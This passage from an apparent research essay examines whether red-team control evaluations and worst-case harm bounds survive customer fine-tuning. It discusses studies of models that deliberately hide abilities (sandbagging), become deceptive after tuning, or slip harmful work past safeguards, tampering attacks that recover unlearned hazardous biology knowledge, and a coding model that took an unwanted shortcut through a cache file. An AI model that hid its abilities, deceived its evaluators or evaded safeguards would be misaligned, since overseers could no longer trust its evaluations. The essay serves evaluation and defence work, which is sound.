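Coherent models that have become misaligned in different ways are a harder case. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They scored each from 0 (no change from the original model) to 1 (the worst possible result).

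Tuned models with the same overall misalignment rate can differ widely in how they misbehave. Among pairs with identical rates on the eight standard questions, 68 percent differed by more than 0.2 on at least one kind of misbehaviour. For example, Gemma-4-31B's average change across all eight kinds was only 0.079, but its deception score rose by 0.425. No other score rose by more than 0.07.

This fits reasonably well with Nadaf's shared direction. The overall rate was a good guide to how much a model had changed, but not to the kind of change. There may be a common tendency towards misbehaviour whose form depends on the training data and the model.

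The form of the misalignment matters for the bound if it affects how often harm gets past the safeguards. In the earlier example, the red team's worst policy completed 40 percent of the harmful tasks and reviewers failed to stop 5 percent of those, which gave a harm rate of 2 percent. Suppose that a customer's oddly misaligned model completes only 10 percent of the tasks, but reviewers fail to stop 30 percent of those because they expect a different kind of misbehaviour. The harm rate is then 0.10 × 0.30, or 3 percent, which breaks the bound even though the model is less capable than the red team's.

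So the reply works only if the red team searched well enough. The original model could already have followed the odd policy, but the red team failed to find it, so premise 2 fails. Fine-tuning didn't cause the red team to miss the policy, but it did make the model more likely to follow it.

None of these studies tested the misaligned models under safeguards, so they don't show that this happens in practice. A red team could check part of it fairly easily by training a few models on published datasets that cause emergent misalignment, then running them through the evaluation alongside its deliberate attack policies. If these models all do less harm than the attack policies, the developer has some evidence that odd misbehaviour isn't especially good at getting past these safeguards.

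### Why alignment results lapse after fine-tuning

An alignment test estimates the q's, which fine-tuning can change. A developer who tested the original Llama-3.3-70B on Herbster and colleagues' questions would have found no misaligned answers. That result would have been correct, but a customer could have learned nothing from it about the version trained on risky financial advice.

A test result from before fine-tuning can still be accurate afterward. Fine-tuning hardly changed GLM-4-9B in the SafeGene study or Qwen3.8-27B in the study by Domingues and colleagues. They suspect that their small adapter affected too little of Qwen, since it left the main mechanism for combining words untouched in 48 of the model's 64 layers. A customer who updated all the weights might get a different result. The developer can't know whether the earlier result still holds without testing the tuned model.

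Zhang and colleagues used the original model's activations on particular questions to predict how misaligned a tuned model's answers to them would be. Their predictions explained about 20 to 50 percent of the variation, which is far too little for a developer to rely on prediction in place of a test.

Screening the customer's training data has limits too. Paulo and colleagues used a safety classifier to rank their examples of bad advice by harmfulness. Removing the 20% rated most harmful didn't significantly change the misalignment rate. Estimating each example's influence on the trained model worked better, but the most influential examples differed between models, so a screen that works for one model may work less well for another. Neither problem affects the worst-case bound, which doesn't depend on predicting how the model's inclinations will change.

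The developer or customer can run a new alignment test on the tuned model, but it should be broad, because the standard questions alone can miss a change. In the study by Domingues and colleagues, the insecure-code dataset produced a misalignment rate of zero on the eight standard questions, averaged over the eight models, but discrimination rose by 0.18 on the fuller set of tests.

Fine-tuning that changes propensity can still affect a control evaluation, because the evaluation assumes that the trusted model isn't hostile. If a customer fine-tunes only the untrusted model, this assumption is unaffected. But if someone also fine-tunes the trusted model, perhaps to help it understand the customer's documents, the earlier evidence that it isn't hostile is no longer valid, as with any other alignment result obtained before fine-tuning. The worst-case bound then can't be relied on until someone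 retests the trusted model.

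## Whether one team's fine-tuning finds what others could reach

A change in a model's inclinations can't invalidate the bound if the red team has already found the most damaging thing the model is able to do. Premise 2 is that the red team came close to finding it. Nobody can check this directly for a real model, because nobody knows the true maximum, M. But researchers can compare what one team finds through fine-tuning with what other people get out of the same weights, or with an ability they know is hidden in the model.

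The meaning of such a comparison depends on what the researchers held out, or kept aside during the test and used only to check its result. They can hold out prompts and check whether fine-tuning revealed at least as much as prompts the evaluators never tried. They can hold out training recipes by having someone else train the same weights with different data, settings or methods. They can also hold out customers, who choose a recipe because it suits their work. The most favourable evidence comes from held-out prompts, although the developer needs to know what customers' fine-tuning would reveal.

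### Other people's prompts

Evaluators can't try every prompt, so Che, Casper and colleagues asked in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) whether changing the model itself would give a more cautious estimate than prompting does.

Most of their experiments concerned unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge from a model. They used eight methods to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and saved eight versions from each method. Another team's published version brought the total to 65 models. They then tried to recover the knowledge with 11 attacks, of which five used only prompts and six tampered with the model by changing its weights or activations. The unlearning had not involved the prompt attacks, so these could stand in for attacks that an evaluator hadn't foreseen.

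On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack, and often much more. The table gives accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing would score about 25 percent.

| Model | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama, nothing unlearned | 70% | 75% | 71% |
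| Unlearned with ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Unlearned with circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Unlearned with RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Unlearned with TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

The fine-tuning was too brief to have taught the models much biology. For six of the eight methods, a single training step restored more than 25 percentage points, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

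Two further checks gave similar results. The UK's AI Security Institute supplied a private attack that most of the team couldn't see, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65 models. Che and colleagues also tested nine versions of the same Llama model that other people had tuned, eight of them to refuse harmful requests, and measured how often attacks could make each one comply. Fine-tuning matched or beat the best of the five prompt attacks on eight of the nine. It generally did not beat Cascade, a private multi-message attack from the company Haize Labs.

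Che and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually made a model look more vulnerable to prompts than it was, which is an error on the side of caution. Their introduction contradicts this result. There they write that fine-tuning can "conservatively over-estimate a model's robustness" to prompts the evaluators haven't seen, which would mean that it makes models look safer than they are.

A cautious estimate can still be inaccurate. The success of the prompt attacks more reliably tracked milder kinds of tampering, such as fine-tuning on harmless text or pruning (deleting the least important weights). The prompt attacks were the best guide to one another, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.97. When Che and colleagues predicted the success of the worst prompt attack from four other attacks, including tampering attacks among the four raised the correlation only from 0.77 to 0.83. This imprecision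 hardly matters for a worst-case bound, which only has to be at least as high as the true value, but it would matter to a developer who wanted to rank models by risk.

The exceptions are more worrying. On the original Llama, which had unlearned nothing, the best prompt attack beat the best tampering attack by four points. Among the nine tuned models, fine-tuning fell short only on the one whose maker had already trained it to comply with everything. In both cases there was little for fine-tuning to restore. Its large advantage elsewhere may therefore reflect how much the defences had suppressed, rather than show that fine-tuning is generally better than prompting. Two models are weak evidence, but they suggest that a red team should keep trying new instructions after retraining the model.

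All the models descend from one small Llama, and most are successive snapshots from the same few training runs, so the figure of 64 out of 65 doesn't mean that fine-tuning gives a safe upper bound 98 percent of the time. Che and colleagues decline to run formal significance tests for this reason. They also found that success at recovering knowledge on one biology test only weakly predicted success on a second, after allowing for the overlap between the two.

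A developer whose red team has fine-tuned the model can be fairly confident that customers who only write prompts won't get much more out of it than the red team did. This assurance covers a large share of customers, but not those who train the model.

### Abilities that the model hides

Researchers can also test fine-tuning on a model whose hidden ability they can measure. They train the model to do a task badly unless its prompt contains a password, and measure how well it does with the password. They then fine-tune the model and measure how close it comes to that performance without the password.

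In simple cases, fine-tuning recovers nearly all of a model's hidden performance. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) built eleven models that underperform unless given a password, and tested them on school science questions. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, and the largest had 32 billion weights. Fine-tuning recovered between 90 and 103 percent of the hidden performance on average, depending on the model. A figure above 100 percent means the model did slightly better than it had with the password. Their own method, which edits activations without changing the weights, did about as well.

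In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team built five models, two of which hid abilities, and a second team had to work out which ones and on what tasks. For both hiding models, which were versions of Llama-3.3-70B, training on a single correct solution to a task recovered everything the model was hiding on that task.

In one case, a model was hiding its skill at a set of computer security puzzles, and training it on one solved puzzle raised its score by about 35 percentage points, while the password raised it by only 13. So the score with the password was not the most the model could do, even though the test was built so that the right answer would be known. Some models that were hiding nothing also improved with training, by around 10 points on certain tasks, so an ordinary model's score before training may also understate what it can do.

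#### Where fine-tuning fell short

For one of the two models, the solved example had to come from the right task. That model hid only its skill at security puzzles, and its puzzle scores didn't improve when it was trained on other tasks or trained to stop refusing harmful requests. The other model hid its abilities on all tasks, and training it on almost any one of them improved its performance on the others.

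During the contest, the second team had 80 person-hours for the stage that allowed training, and it ran out of time before it trained any model on the puzzles. It classified two of the five models correctly. The researchers ran the training that would have exposed the hidden skill only after the contest. The team had a method that worked but hadn't applied it everywhere, which is probably a common way for premise 2 to fail.

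Even when a team does apply fine-tuning, it can also fail to recover an ability the model still has. Le and colleagues added circuit breaking, a form of protective training, to one of their password models. With the password, the model's accuracy stayed within 4 points of the original's, so it still had the ability. Without the password, fine-tuning recovered at most 19 percent of the gap.

Circuit breaking also appears in the table above, where the best tampering attack raised accuracy from 26 to 66 percent. The original model scored 70 percent, so the attack recovered about 91 percent of the accuracy that unlearning had removed. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say why their results are so far apart. But a developer who had seen only one of them would have gotten the wrong idea of how much fine-tuning generally recovers from a model protected this way.

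Standard fine-tuning may not recover all of a model's hidden capability, even where it seems to work. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, looked for the internal components whose connections weaken most when a model underperforms on purpose. They report that using this information improves existing elicitation methods, including those that change the weights, which would not be possible if those methods already recovered everything.

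#### What a shortfall does to the bound

Suppose a model could complete 40 percent of the harmful tasks but deliberately completes only 10 percent during evaluation. If the safeguards miss 5 percent of completed tasks, as in the earlier example, the model's true harm rate is 2 percent. The rate the developer reports depends on how much of the hidden 30 percentage points the red team recovers.

| Share of the hidden ability recovered | Tasks completed in the test | Reported bound | Shortfall e |
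|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 2% | 0 |
| 90% | 37% | 1.85% | 0.15 points |
| 19% | 15.7% | about 0.8% | about 1.2 points |

A developer could cover a shortfall of 0.15 points by adding a modest margin. In the bottom row, the true rate is about two and a half times the reported one, and the developer could not tell this from the test result.

Nobody has shown that the recovery rates from these experiments carry over to harmful tasks behind safeguards. Taylor and colleagues warn that models that researchers have password-locked may be easier to elicit than models that hide abilities for their own reasons, which might adapt to the attempt. They offer no quantitative guarantee because they studied only ten models and one team of investigators. Their tasks also had clear right answers. Open-ended work such as research may have no correct solution to train on, so a red team would have to fall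 back on reinforcement learning or hope that training on other tasks carries over.

So the recovery rate of 90 percent or more is best read as what fine-tuning achieves when the evaluators know which ability to look for and can supply a good example of it. A developer that suspects a particular dangerous ability can often meet both conditions, but meeting them is much harder for abilities that nobody on the red team has thought to test.

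### Other people's training recipes

A customer who fine-tunes the model chooses a training recipe, so it matters whether one team can find recipes as effective as another's. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) note in *TamperBench* that papers on defences against harmful fine-tuning often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. But when outside teams attack such defences, the best hold for only several hundred steps.

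These numbers come from a review by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, but the review gives only the outside figure in training steps. In it, the defences' makers report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, and a step usually processes several examples at once. At 16 examples per step, 5,000 examples come to about 310 steps, which would leave no gap, while 50,000 come to about 3,100. Part of the contrast may therefore come from the difference in units, though probably not all of it.

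The makers of a defence may also find fewer weaknesses than outsiders do, without any dishonesty, because they want the defence to hold. A control red team wants its attack to succeed, so it should search harder. Even so, the comparison shows that competent people can fine-tune a set of weights and wrongly conclude that there is little to find.

To address this, Hossain and colleagues searched systematically, running nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models. They tried 40 different settings for each pairing of attack and model, or 7,560 trials in all. Another model scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. For each pairing, they kept the most harmful version that had lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general ability. Every model had at least one version that scored above 0.74 for harmfulness, including five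 models with special protection against tampering, whose weights came from the makers of the defences.

These scores show how much the result depends on the search, although, like misalignment rates, they aren't harm rates under safeguards. One family of attacks was usually the most severe, so a team that left it out would usually have reported too low a maximum. When Hossain and colleagues relaxed the limit on lost ability from 10 to 20 percent, they found even more harmful versions, with especially large jumps for two small Qwen models. With no limit, some versions looked very harmful but had lost so much ability that they might be of little practical use to an attacker.

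There is some reason to hope that a few recipes can stand in for many. In the unlearning experiments, Che and colleagues found that three underlying patterns accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how well the 11 attacks worked on different models, which suggests that the attacks exploit related weaknesses. But the two kinds of harmful fine-tuning stood apart from everything else, and they also differed a good deal from each other. Against TAR, only one of nine fine-tuning runs recovered more than 10 percentage points. A team that had tried any of the other eight would have thought the defence sound. (Little hung on it in practice, because the TAR models could barely write fluent text.)

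Casper and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows which attack settings an evaluator has to try and which are redundant. Defences that withstand some kinds of tampering fail against others, and the choice of training data makes a large difference. Besides fine-tuning, people merge models and compress them to run on cheaper hardware, and researchers have found that both can weaken a model's safety training. Casper and colleagues say that researchers have studied merging and compression much less as deliberate attacks on tamper-resistant models.

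Trying many fine-tuning recipes is affordable. Casper and colleagues estimate that even an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Testing each resulting model with full safeguards and human reviewers costs far more. A red team could train hundreds of versions, screen them with a quick test of ability, and fully evaluate only the most promising. The screening might discard the worst version, but this should still work better than carefully evaluating a single recipe.

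TamperBench's grid of results would also allow a simple check on premise 2. A developer could leave out each of the nine attacks in turn, take the worst result from the other eight, and see how often and by how much the omitted attack exceeds it. If the excess were usually small, the developer could roughly estimate the shortfall e for an unfamiliar recipe. If it were often large, a bound based on a few recipes would deserve little trust.

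### Other people's purposes

Researchers designed every fine-tuning recipe in these studies, either to elicit something from the model or to imitate harmless training and see what it broke. None of the studies held out customers' own recipes to test against.

To exceed the red team's worst policy, a company training an invoice-sorter would have to find by accident something that a deliberate search had missed. This could happen in a case like the security puzzles, where training on other tasks left the model's skill hidden and one solved puzzle revealed it. If a red team had skipped that kind of task, a customer with good worked examples could have recovered the skill without special expertise and without knowing that the model had it. The ability was already in the released weights, within the red team's reach, so the red team's bound would have been too low even before the customer trained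 the model. A developer can reduce this risk by asking what kinds of task its customers train on and having its red team train on those too.

A developer could also sample its customers' models. Suppose it picks 19 at random, measures each one's harm rate under the tested safeguards, and notes the highest. If it picks a twentieth the same way, the chance that this model exceeds that highest rate is at most 1 in 20, because each of the 20 was equally likely to be the worst. This holds however the customers trained their models, and no amount of red-teaming provides this kind of guarantee. But the guarantee is weak, since it would still allow for about 100 exceptions across 2,000 customers. The measured rates also reflect only default behavior, so a tuned model that hides what it can do would pass unless the developer also trained it to use its full abilities.

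## Customer data and compute that add new abilities

In the comparisons so far, the released weights usually already had the ability, and the question was whether the red team would find it. Customer B's model, however, may have learned its extra skill from the company's specialised records. If so, a red team without similar data might never have found that skill in the original weights, however long it searched.

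### Eliciting an ability and teaching one

Fine-tuning can raise a model's score by eliciting an ability it already has or by teaching it a new one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that the usual measurements don't separate the two, because a model may fail a task before training and improve afterward in either case. The difference matters for safety because eliciting a hidden ability may take very little data and money, while teaching a new one takes more.

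Their measure estimates how much useful information a model absorbs in training. Just before the model trains on each example, the researchers note the probability p it gives to the correct answer and compute −log₂ p, the answer's cost in bits. An answer with probability one half costs 1 bit, and one with probability one quarter costs 2. If ℓᵢ is the cost of the i-th training answer and L is the finished model's average cost on new answers of the same kind, then the excess description length is

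EDL = (ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L).

Suppose two models each train on 1,000 examples, and both go from 2 bits per answer to 0.2. One reaches 0.2 after ten examples and stays there, so its EDL is 10 × 1.8, or 18 bits. The other improves steadily over all 1,000 examples. Its answers take an average of 0.9 bits more during training than at the end, so its EDL is 900 bits. Their scores before and after training are the same, but the second model absorbed fifty times as much information, so its training looks like teaching and the first model's looks like elicitation.

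The measure depends on the training method, and the first examples may only teach the model the expected answer format. Still, *Bits That Count*, which applies the measure to real models, reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching for comparable performance, and that a single example is sometimes enough.

Elicitation also needs few trainable weights. According to *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training between 10 and 100 randomly chosen weights can recover up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands can recover 95 percent. The small adapter described earlier had 131,072 trainable weights for one block alone. A red team that trains only an adapter may therefore elicit most of the model's hidden abilities but be poorly equipped to teach it new ones. *Bits That Count*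 finds limits on how much information a given number of trainable weights can absorb, which predict when adapters will do worse than full fine-tuning.

In practice, the boundary between eliciting knowledge and teaching it is gradual. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) followed models as they learned to match medical terms to their catalogue numbers. The best predictor of how quickly a model learned a pair was whether it had some trace of that pair before training. A customer's records will probably contain many facts that the model partly knows, so training on those records will elicit some facts and teach others.

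Teaching can also seem to fail for a long time before it works. In one of Donoway and colleagues' toy models, a task requires many separate pieces of knowledge, and each training example supplies one at random. If the task requires all of 100 pieces, the model needs about 519 examples on average to see them all. After 200 examples, it will have seen about 87. A red team with 200 examples might therefore conclude that the model can't learn the task, and a customer with 1,000 might then teach it. Real tasks usually give partial credit for partial knowledge, so the change should be less abrupt, but a lack of improvement on a small dataset is still weak evidence about what a large one would do.

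### Why the original bound doesn't cover taught abilities

Teaching a model can change the harm rates of its policies or add policies that it couldn't carry out before, which a change in propensity can't do.

The highest harm rate that anyone could reach by training the released weights, under the tested safeguards, depends on their data and compute. The worst policy the red team found can't exceed the limit for the red team's own data and compute. A customer with different data and compute may have a higher or lower limit. The evaluation doesn't measure the difference, because every model in it came from the red team's data and compute.

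A developer can sometimes calculate the highest harm rate that a customer's training could cause. In the earlier example, the safeguards failed to stop 5 percent of completed harmful tasks. If the training improves only the completion rate, which can't exceed 100 percent, the harm rate can't exceed 1.00 × 0.05, or 5 percent. A developer who can tolerate that rate doesn't need to know what the customer's data contains.

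But this holds only if the safeguards still stop the same share of completed tasks. A more skilled model may succeed at harder tasks, which reviewers find harder to judge, or make fewer mistakes that draw their attention. If 15 percent of completed tasks got past the safeguards, the worst case would be 15 percent. The arithmetic therefore works best for safeguards whose effectiveness doesn't depend on the model's skill, such as cutting off its access to a database.

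### Cursor's Composer 2

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has shown how much a company can add to someone else's model. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes building a coding model from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them at a time.

Cursor first continued pretraining the model on a large collection of text, mostly code. It used most of the compute for this pretraining on passages of about 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), then trained the model on passages of up to 256,000 tokens. After that, it did a short round of supervised fine-tuning on coding tasks.

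Cursor then trained the model with reinforcement learning in an imitation of its product. The model had the same kinds of tools as in real use, including file editing, code search and a command line. It worked in virtual machines that could each run a full development environment. Training updated all the weights, and Cursor gave the model more of the harder tasks later in the run.

The report compares the resulting model with the original on three tests. Cursor ran Kimi K2.5 in its own software, and for the two public tests the report also lists the scores that Kimi's developer reported.

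| Test | Kimi K2.5 (Cursor's run) | Kimi K2.5 (developer's figure) | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | – | 61.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |

The 25.3-point gain on CursorBench is the most impressive and the hardest to interpret. Cursor built this test from its own engineers' work, and the tasks are large, with a median of 181 changed lines of code against 7 to 10 in the SWE-bench tests. But Composer 2 had trained in the software that ran the test and Kimi K2.5 had not, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with the tools. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which consists of bug reports in several programming languages, the gain falls from 8.6 points to 0.7 with the developer's figure. Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, is the better evidence because Composer 2 leads by at least 10.9 points on either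 figure.

Some of this improvement probably came from the model learning new abilities. In a side experiment, Cursor gave a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of continued pretraining, followed by the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The versions that were better at predicting code after pretraining later earned higher rewards. Three versions of one model are limited evidence, but the extra pretraining should have made less difference if reinforcement learning had only been bringing out what Qwen already knew.

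#### How much of the training was Cursor's

Cursor did not mention Kimi when it released Composer 2 in March 2026, and the connection became public only after Moonshot employees examined the model. Lee Robinson, a Cursor employee, then said that about a quarter of Composer 2 came from the base model. *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (The Decoder, 2026) describes this as a quarter of the pretraining, while Digital Applied (2026) describes it as a quarter of the compute. The second reading makes more sense because much of Cursor's work was reinforcement learning. It would mean that Cursor used about three times as much compute on Composer 2 as had gone into Kimi K2.5.

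For Composer 2.5, released in May, the reported share is higher still. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* describes a chart that attributes 85 percent of the compute to Cursor's own training and 7.5 percent each to Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5. The text of Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* confirms that the model has the same base as Composer 2 and trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks, but it doesn't state the 85 percent, so that figure rests on BestHub's account of the chart. Cursor also had a reason to emphasise its own contribution, because it had just been criticised for leaving out Moonshot's.

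Composer 2 shows that "fine-tuning" can mean more training than the base model itself received. A red team that had spent a few weeks training Kimi K2.5, the open-weight base model, would have had little basis for a claim about what Cursor went on to build. But Composer 2 is not an example of a customer breaking a worst-case bound, because there is no known control evaluation of Kimi K2.5 that it could have undermined. Moonshot also congratulated Cursor and described an authorised commercial partnership, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026). Amazon's Nova Forge offers customers of a closed model some of the same training opportunities, though not necessarily on the scale of Composer 2.

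### What OpenAI's worst-case training covered

In its 2025 study of gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to anticipate such customers. Wallace and colleagues took a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b and trained it further with the reinforcement learning system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. They first rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero while largely preserving its other abilities. They then trained it in biology and cybersecurity.

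For biology, the model learned to search the web while it worked. The training data combined public and in-house question sets, browsing tasks from OpenAI's research agent, and laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors. The model had lagged furthest behind human experts at spotting such errors, and it still fell short of them after this training. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. It generally outperformed the other open-weight models in the comparison (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking), but those had not received the same extra training.

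Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 cybersecurity puzzles in which the solver must exploit a weakness in a program to find hidden text. The model had a command line and web access. They then tested it on held-out professional-level puzzles and five simulated computer networks. Its score on the puzzles rose slightly, by less than the margin of error. None of the models they tested completed any of the networks without hints. Training on correct solutions from a stronger model didn't help, and none of the other methods they tried added more than four points.

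The biology gains came partly from removing refusals and partly from greater ability. The original model had never refused the cybersecurity tasks.

#### Which customers it anticipated

The assumed budget of at least a million dollars in computing time covers most companies that fine-tune a model. Even a job on 1,000 GPUs, like the largest ones Snowflake's customer described, would have to run for three weeks to cost that much at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. But the assumption that the adversary couldn't train a comparable model from scratch doesn't fit a company that uses three times its base model's compute for further training. Cursor is now training a larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI.

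The study also relied mainly on reinforcement learning and included no continued pretraining. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that restoring the biology documents OpenAI had filtered out might have raised performance further, but they have some evidence that the effect would be small. OpenAI's o4-mini was pretrained on about twice as much biology text as gpt-oss, yet it did no better on the biology tests once both models had been trained not to refuse. This suggests that adding general biology text would help little, but it is weaker evidence about a drug company's unpublished laboratory records.

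Data is probably the larger gap. The training set was small and uneven, with many cryptography puzzles but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Some customers also own data that nobody else can collect. A security company, for example, may have years of case files on the kind of problem that the training set lacked.

The study didn't test AI self-improvement, a third risk that OpenAI tracks. Wallace and colleagues thought incremental fine-tuning was unlikely to do much to improve the agentic skills it requires (planning and carrying out long tasks with tools). Composer 2's Terminal-Bench score suggests that this judgement may not hold for larger training runs, although software engineering is only part of AI research.

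A red team doesn't necessarily have less compute than a customer. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-Red* that OpenAI trained an automated attacker with about as much compute as some of its largest reinforcement learning runs for production models. But compute doesn't replace a customer's private records, so a developer would have to obtain similar records or ask the customer to share them.

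### Whether reinforcement learning adds new solutions

OpenAI's study relied on reinforcement learning, and so do many customers with large budgets. If this kind of training only makes a model's existing solutions more likely, the red team could have elicited anything a customer gets from it. If it can also produce new solutions, premise 1 is in doubt.

Researchers usually study this question by giving a model many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

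pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a model solves a problem 2 percent of the time, its pass@1 on that problem is 2 percent, but its pass@64 is about 73 percent. Training that raises the solve rate to 50 percent makes the model far more useful, but a user could already have obtained a solution by sampling the original model repeatedly. Testing whether training added a new ability therefore requires problems that the original model never or almost never solves.

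*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) found that the base model could already produce the reasoning of models trained with reinforcement learning. The range of problems a model could solve often shrank as training went on. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, did add new ways of reasoning, though it doesn't always help, as OpenAI found with its cybersecurity puzzles. ProRL, a reply published the same year, argued that reinforcement learning can extend a model's range if training continues long enough.

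*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) could reconcile the two results. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning increased pass@128 only if pretraining had not covered the task heavily and the training problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Yue and colleagues had tested mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers well. Studies that found real gains had mostly used artificial tasks that pretraining barely covers.

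#### The evidence from 2026

Some newer results still support Yue and colleagues. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points, but its pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. The author concludes that such training doesn't expand what a model can do. The drop is weak evidence for this, though, because the two rates match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, so the difference may be a single problem.

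Cursor reports the opposite pattern. During Composer 2's training, its average score and its best score over several attempts both rose, which Cursor takes as a sign that the model was reaching more correct solutions. But the best score over a few attempts can also rise when training only makes existing solutions more likely. If the chance of solving a problem on one attempt rises from 1 to 30 percent, the chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts (pass@8) rises from about 8 to 94 percent, even though the original model could already solve it. In *What Broke & Why*, pass@16 also rose, and the trend reversed only at 64 attempts. Cursor's result would be more convincing if the original model had failed the same tasks over hundreds of attempts.

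The papers agree more about why ordinary reinforcement learning stalls. It needs some successful attempts to reward, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems the model never solves are the ones that would extend its range. Something else has to produce the first successes. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) got its best results over 32 attempts by training on worked solutions and rewards in parallel, but found that the model's range expanded reliably only when pretraining had given it enough latent ability. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) gives continued training before reinforcement learning a similar role, because it can supply missing basic skills, which reinforcement learning then combines and strengthens.

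By late 2026, the main question is what has to come before reinforcement learning for it to add abilities, more than whether it can add them. A customer who writes a grader and runs a standard job will probably get a model that does more reliably what it could already do. Cursor's sequence of continued pretraining, worked examples and then reinforcement learning is much closer to what these papers recommend for adding new abilities.

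#### Why making a solution likelier can be enough

The dispute matters less for a worst-case bound than it may seem, because reinforcement learning can break the bound without adding new abilities. Suppose the original model completes a harmful task once in 1,000 attempts, and the safeguards fail to stop 5 percent of completed tasks. The harm rate is then 0.005 percent, and a red team that tries the task a few hundred times will probably see no success. If a customer's reinforcement learning raises the completion rate to 50 percent, Yue and colleagues could fairly say that the model has learned nothing new, but the harm rate rises to 2.5 percent, which breaks a bound of 2 percent.

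The remedy depends on who is right. More searching by the red team would help only if the model could already produce the solution. Otherwise, the developer needs different data or a separate test.

However, training doesn't always make a model more likely to find a solution it can already reach. Wallace and colleagues estimated that their cybersecurity model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75 percent of the professional puzzles. The model could therefore solve many of them given enough attempts, but reinforcement learning on related puzzles had barely improved its success on a single attempt.

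### When a domain skill bears on harm

Most skills that customers teach a model are irrelevant to harmful tasks. Learning a company's invoice codes doesn't help a model steal data from a server, however much invoice data it trains on. A useful test of relevance is whether the skill improves a step at which the harmful task would otherwise fail.

In a simplified version of Customer B's case, each harmful task has three stages, which the original model passes with probabilities of 90, 80 and 56 percent, so it completes about 40 percent of the tasks (0.90 × 0.80 × 0.56). Training the model to always pass the first stage raises this only to about 45 percent. Training that raises the last stage to 97 percent brings it to 70 percent, which is Customer B's figure. The records had such a large effect because they happened to improve the model's weakest stage.

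The subject of the training data can be a poor guide to which stage it will improve. Most of the failures that Wallace and colleagues saw in cybersecurity had little to do with security. The model misjudged time limits, wasted time on slow commands, had trouble with its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early. A customer who trained it on long, ordinary programming jobs might fix these faults without including any security examples. Cursor says its reinforcement learning aims to improve, among other things, accuracy in multi-step work and coherence over long tasks. It reports software tests but not cybersecurity tests, so it is unclear whether Composer 2 improved at cybersecurity.

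Cursor also gives examples of ordinary training making a model more resourceful in general. In some of its tasks, Composer 2.5 had to rebuild a feature that had been removed from a program. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered part of the deleted code. Cursor treats this as an unwanted shortcut, but it took skill, and similar skill could be useful in harmful tasks unrelated to rebuilding features.

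In biology, by contrast, specialist knowledge does seem to be a weak stage, since the OpenAI model still lagged behind experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. A company that trains a model on its own record of failed experiments would be targeting that weakness directly, though for legitimate reasons. That customer deserves more attention from the developer than one with ten times as much data on tax law.

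Specialisation can also make a model less dangerous. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger said Composer 2 wouldn't be able to write poems or help with taxes, according to The Decoder. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* found that supervised fine-tuning typically reduced a model's general abilities, while reinforcement learning from the base model affected them least. If a harmful task needs several skills, a customer's training may strengthen one and weaken another. A large training run therefore doesn't necessarily raise the harm rate, but a developer would have to test the tuned model to know.

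A developer without the customer's data could still test how much a skill would help by giving the model the answer to the relevant stage. Wallace and colleagues similarly gave their models hints in the simulated networks. In the example above, a perfect answer to the last stage would raise the completion rate to 0.90 × 0.80, or 72 percent, and the harm rate to 3.6 percent if the safeguards still missed 5 percent. That figure would cover Customer B, at 3.5 percent, and any other customer whose training improved only that stage, however much data they had.

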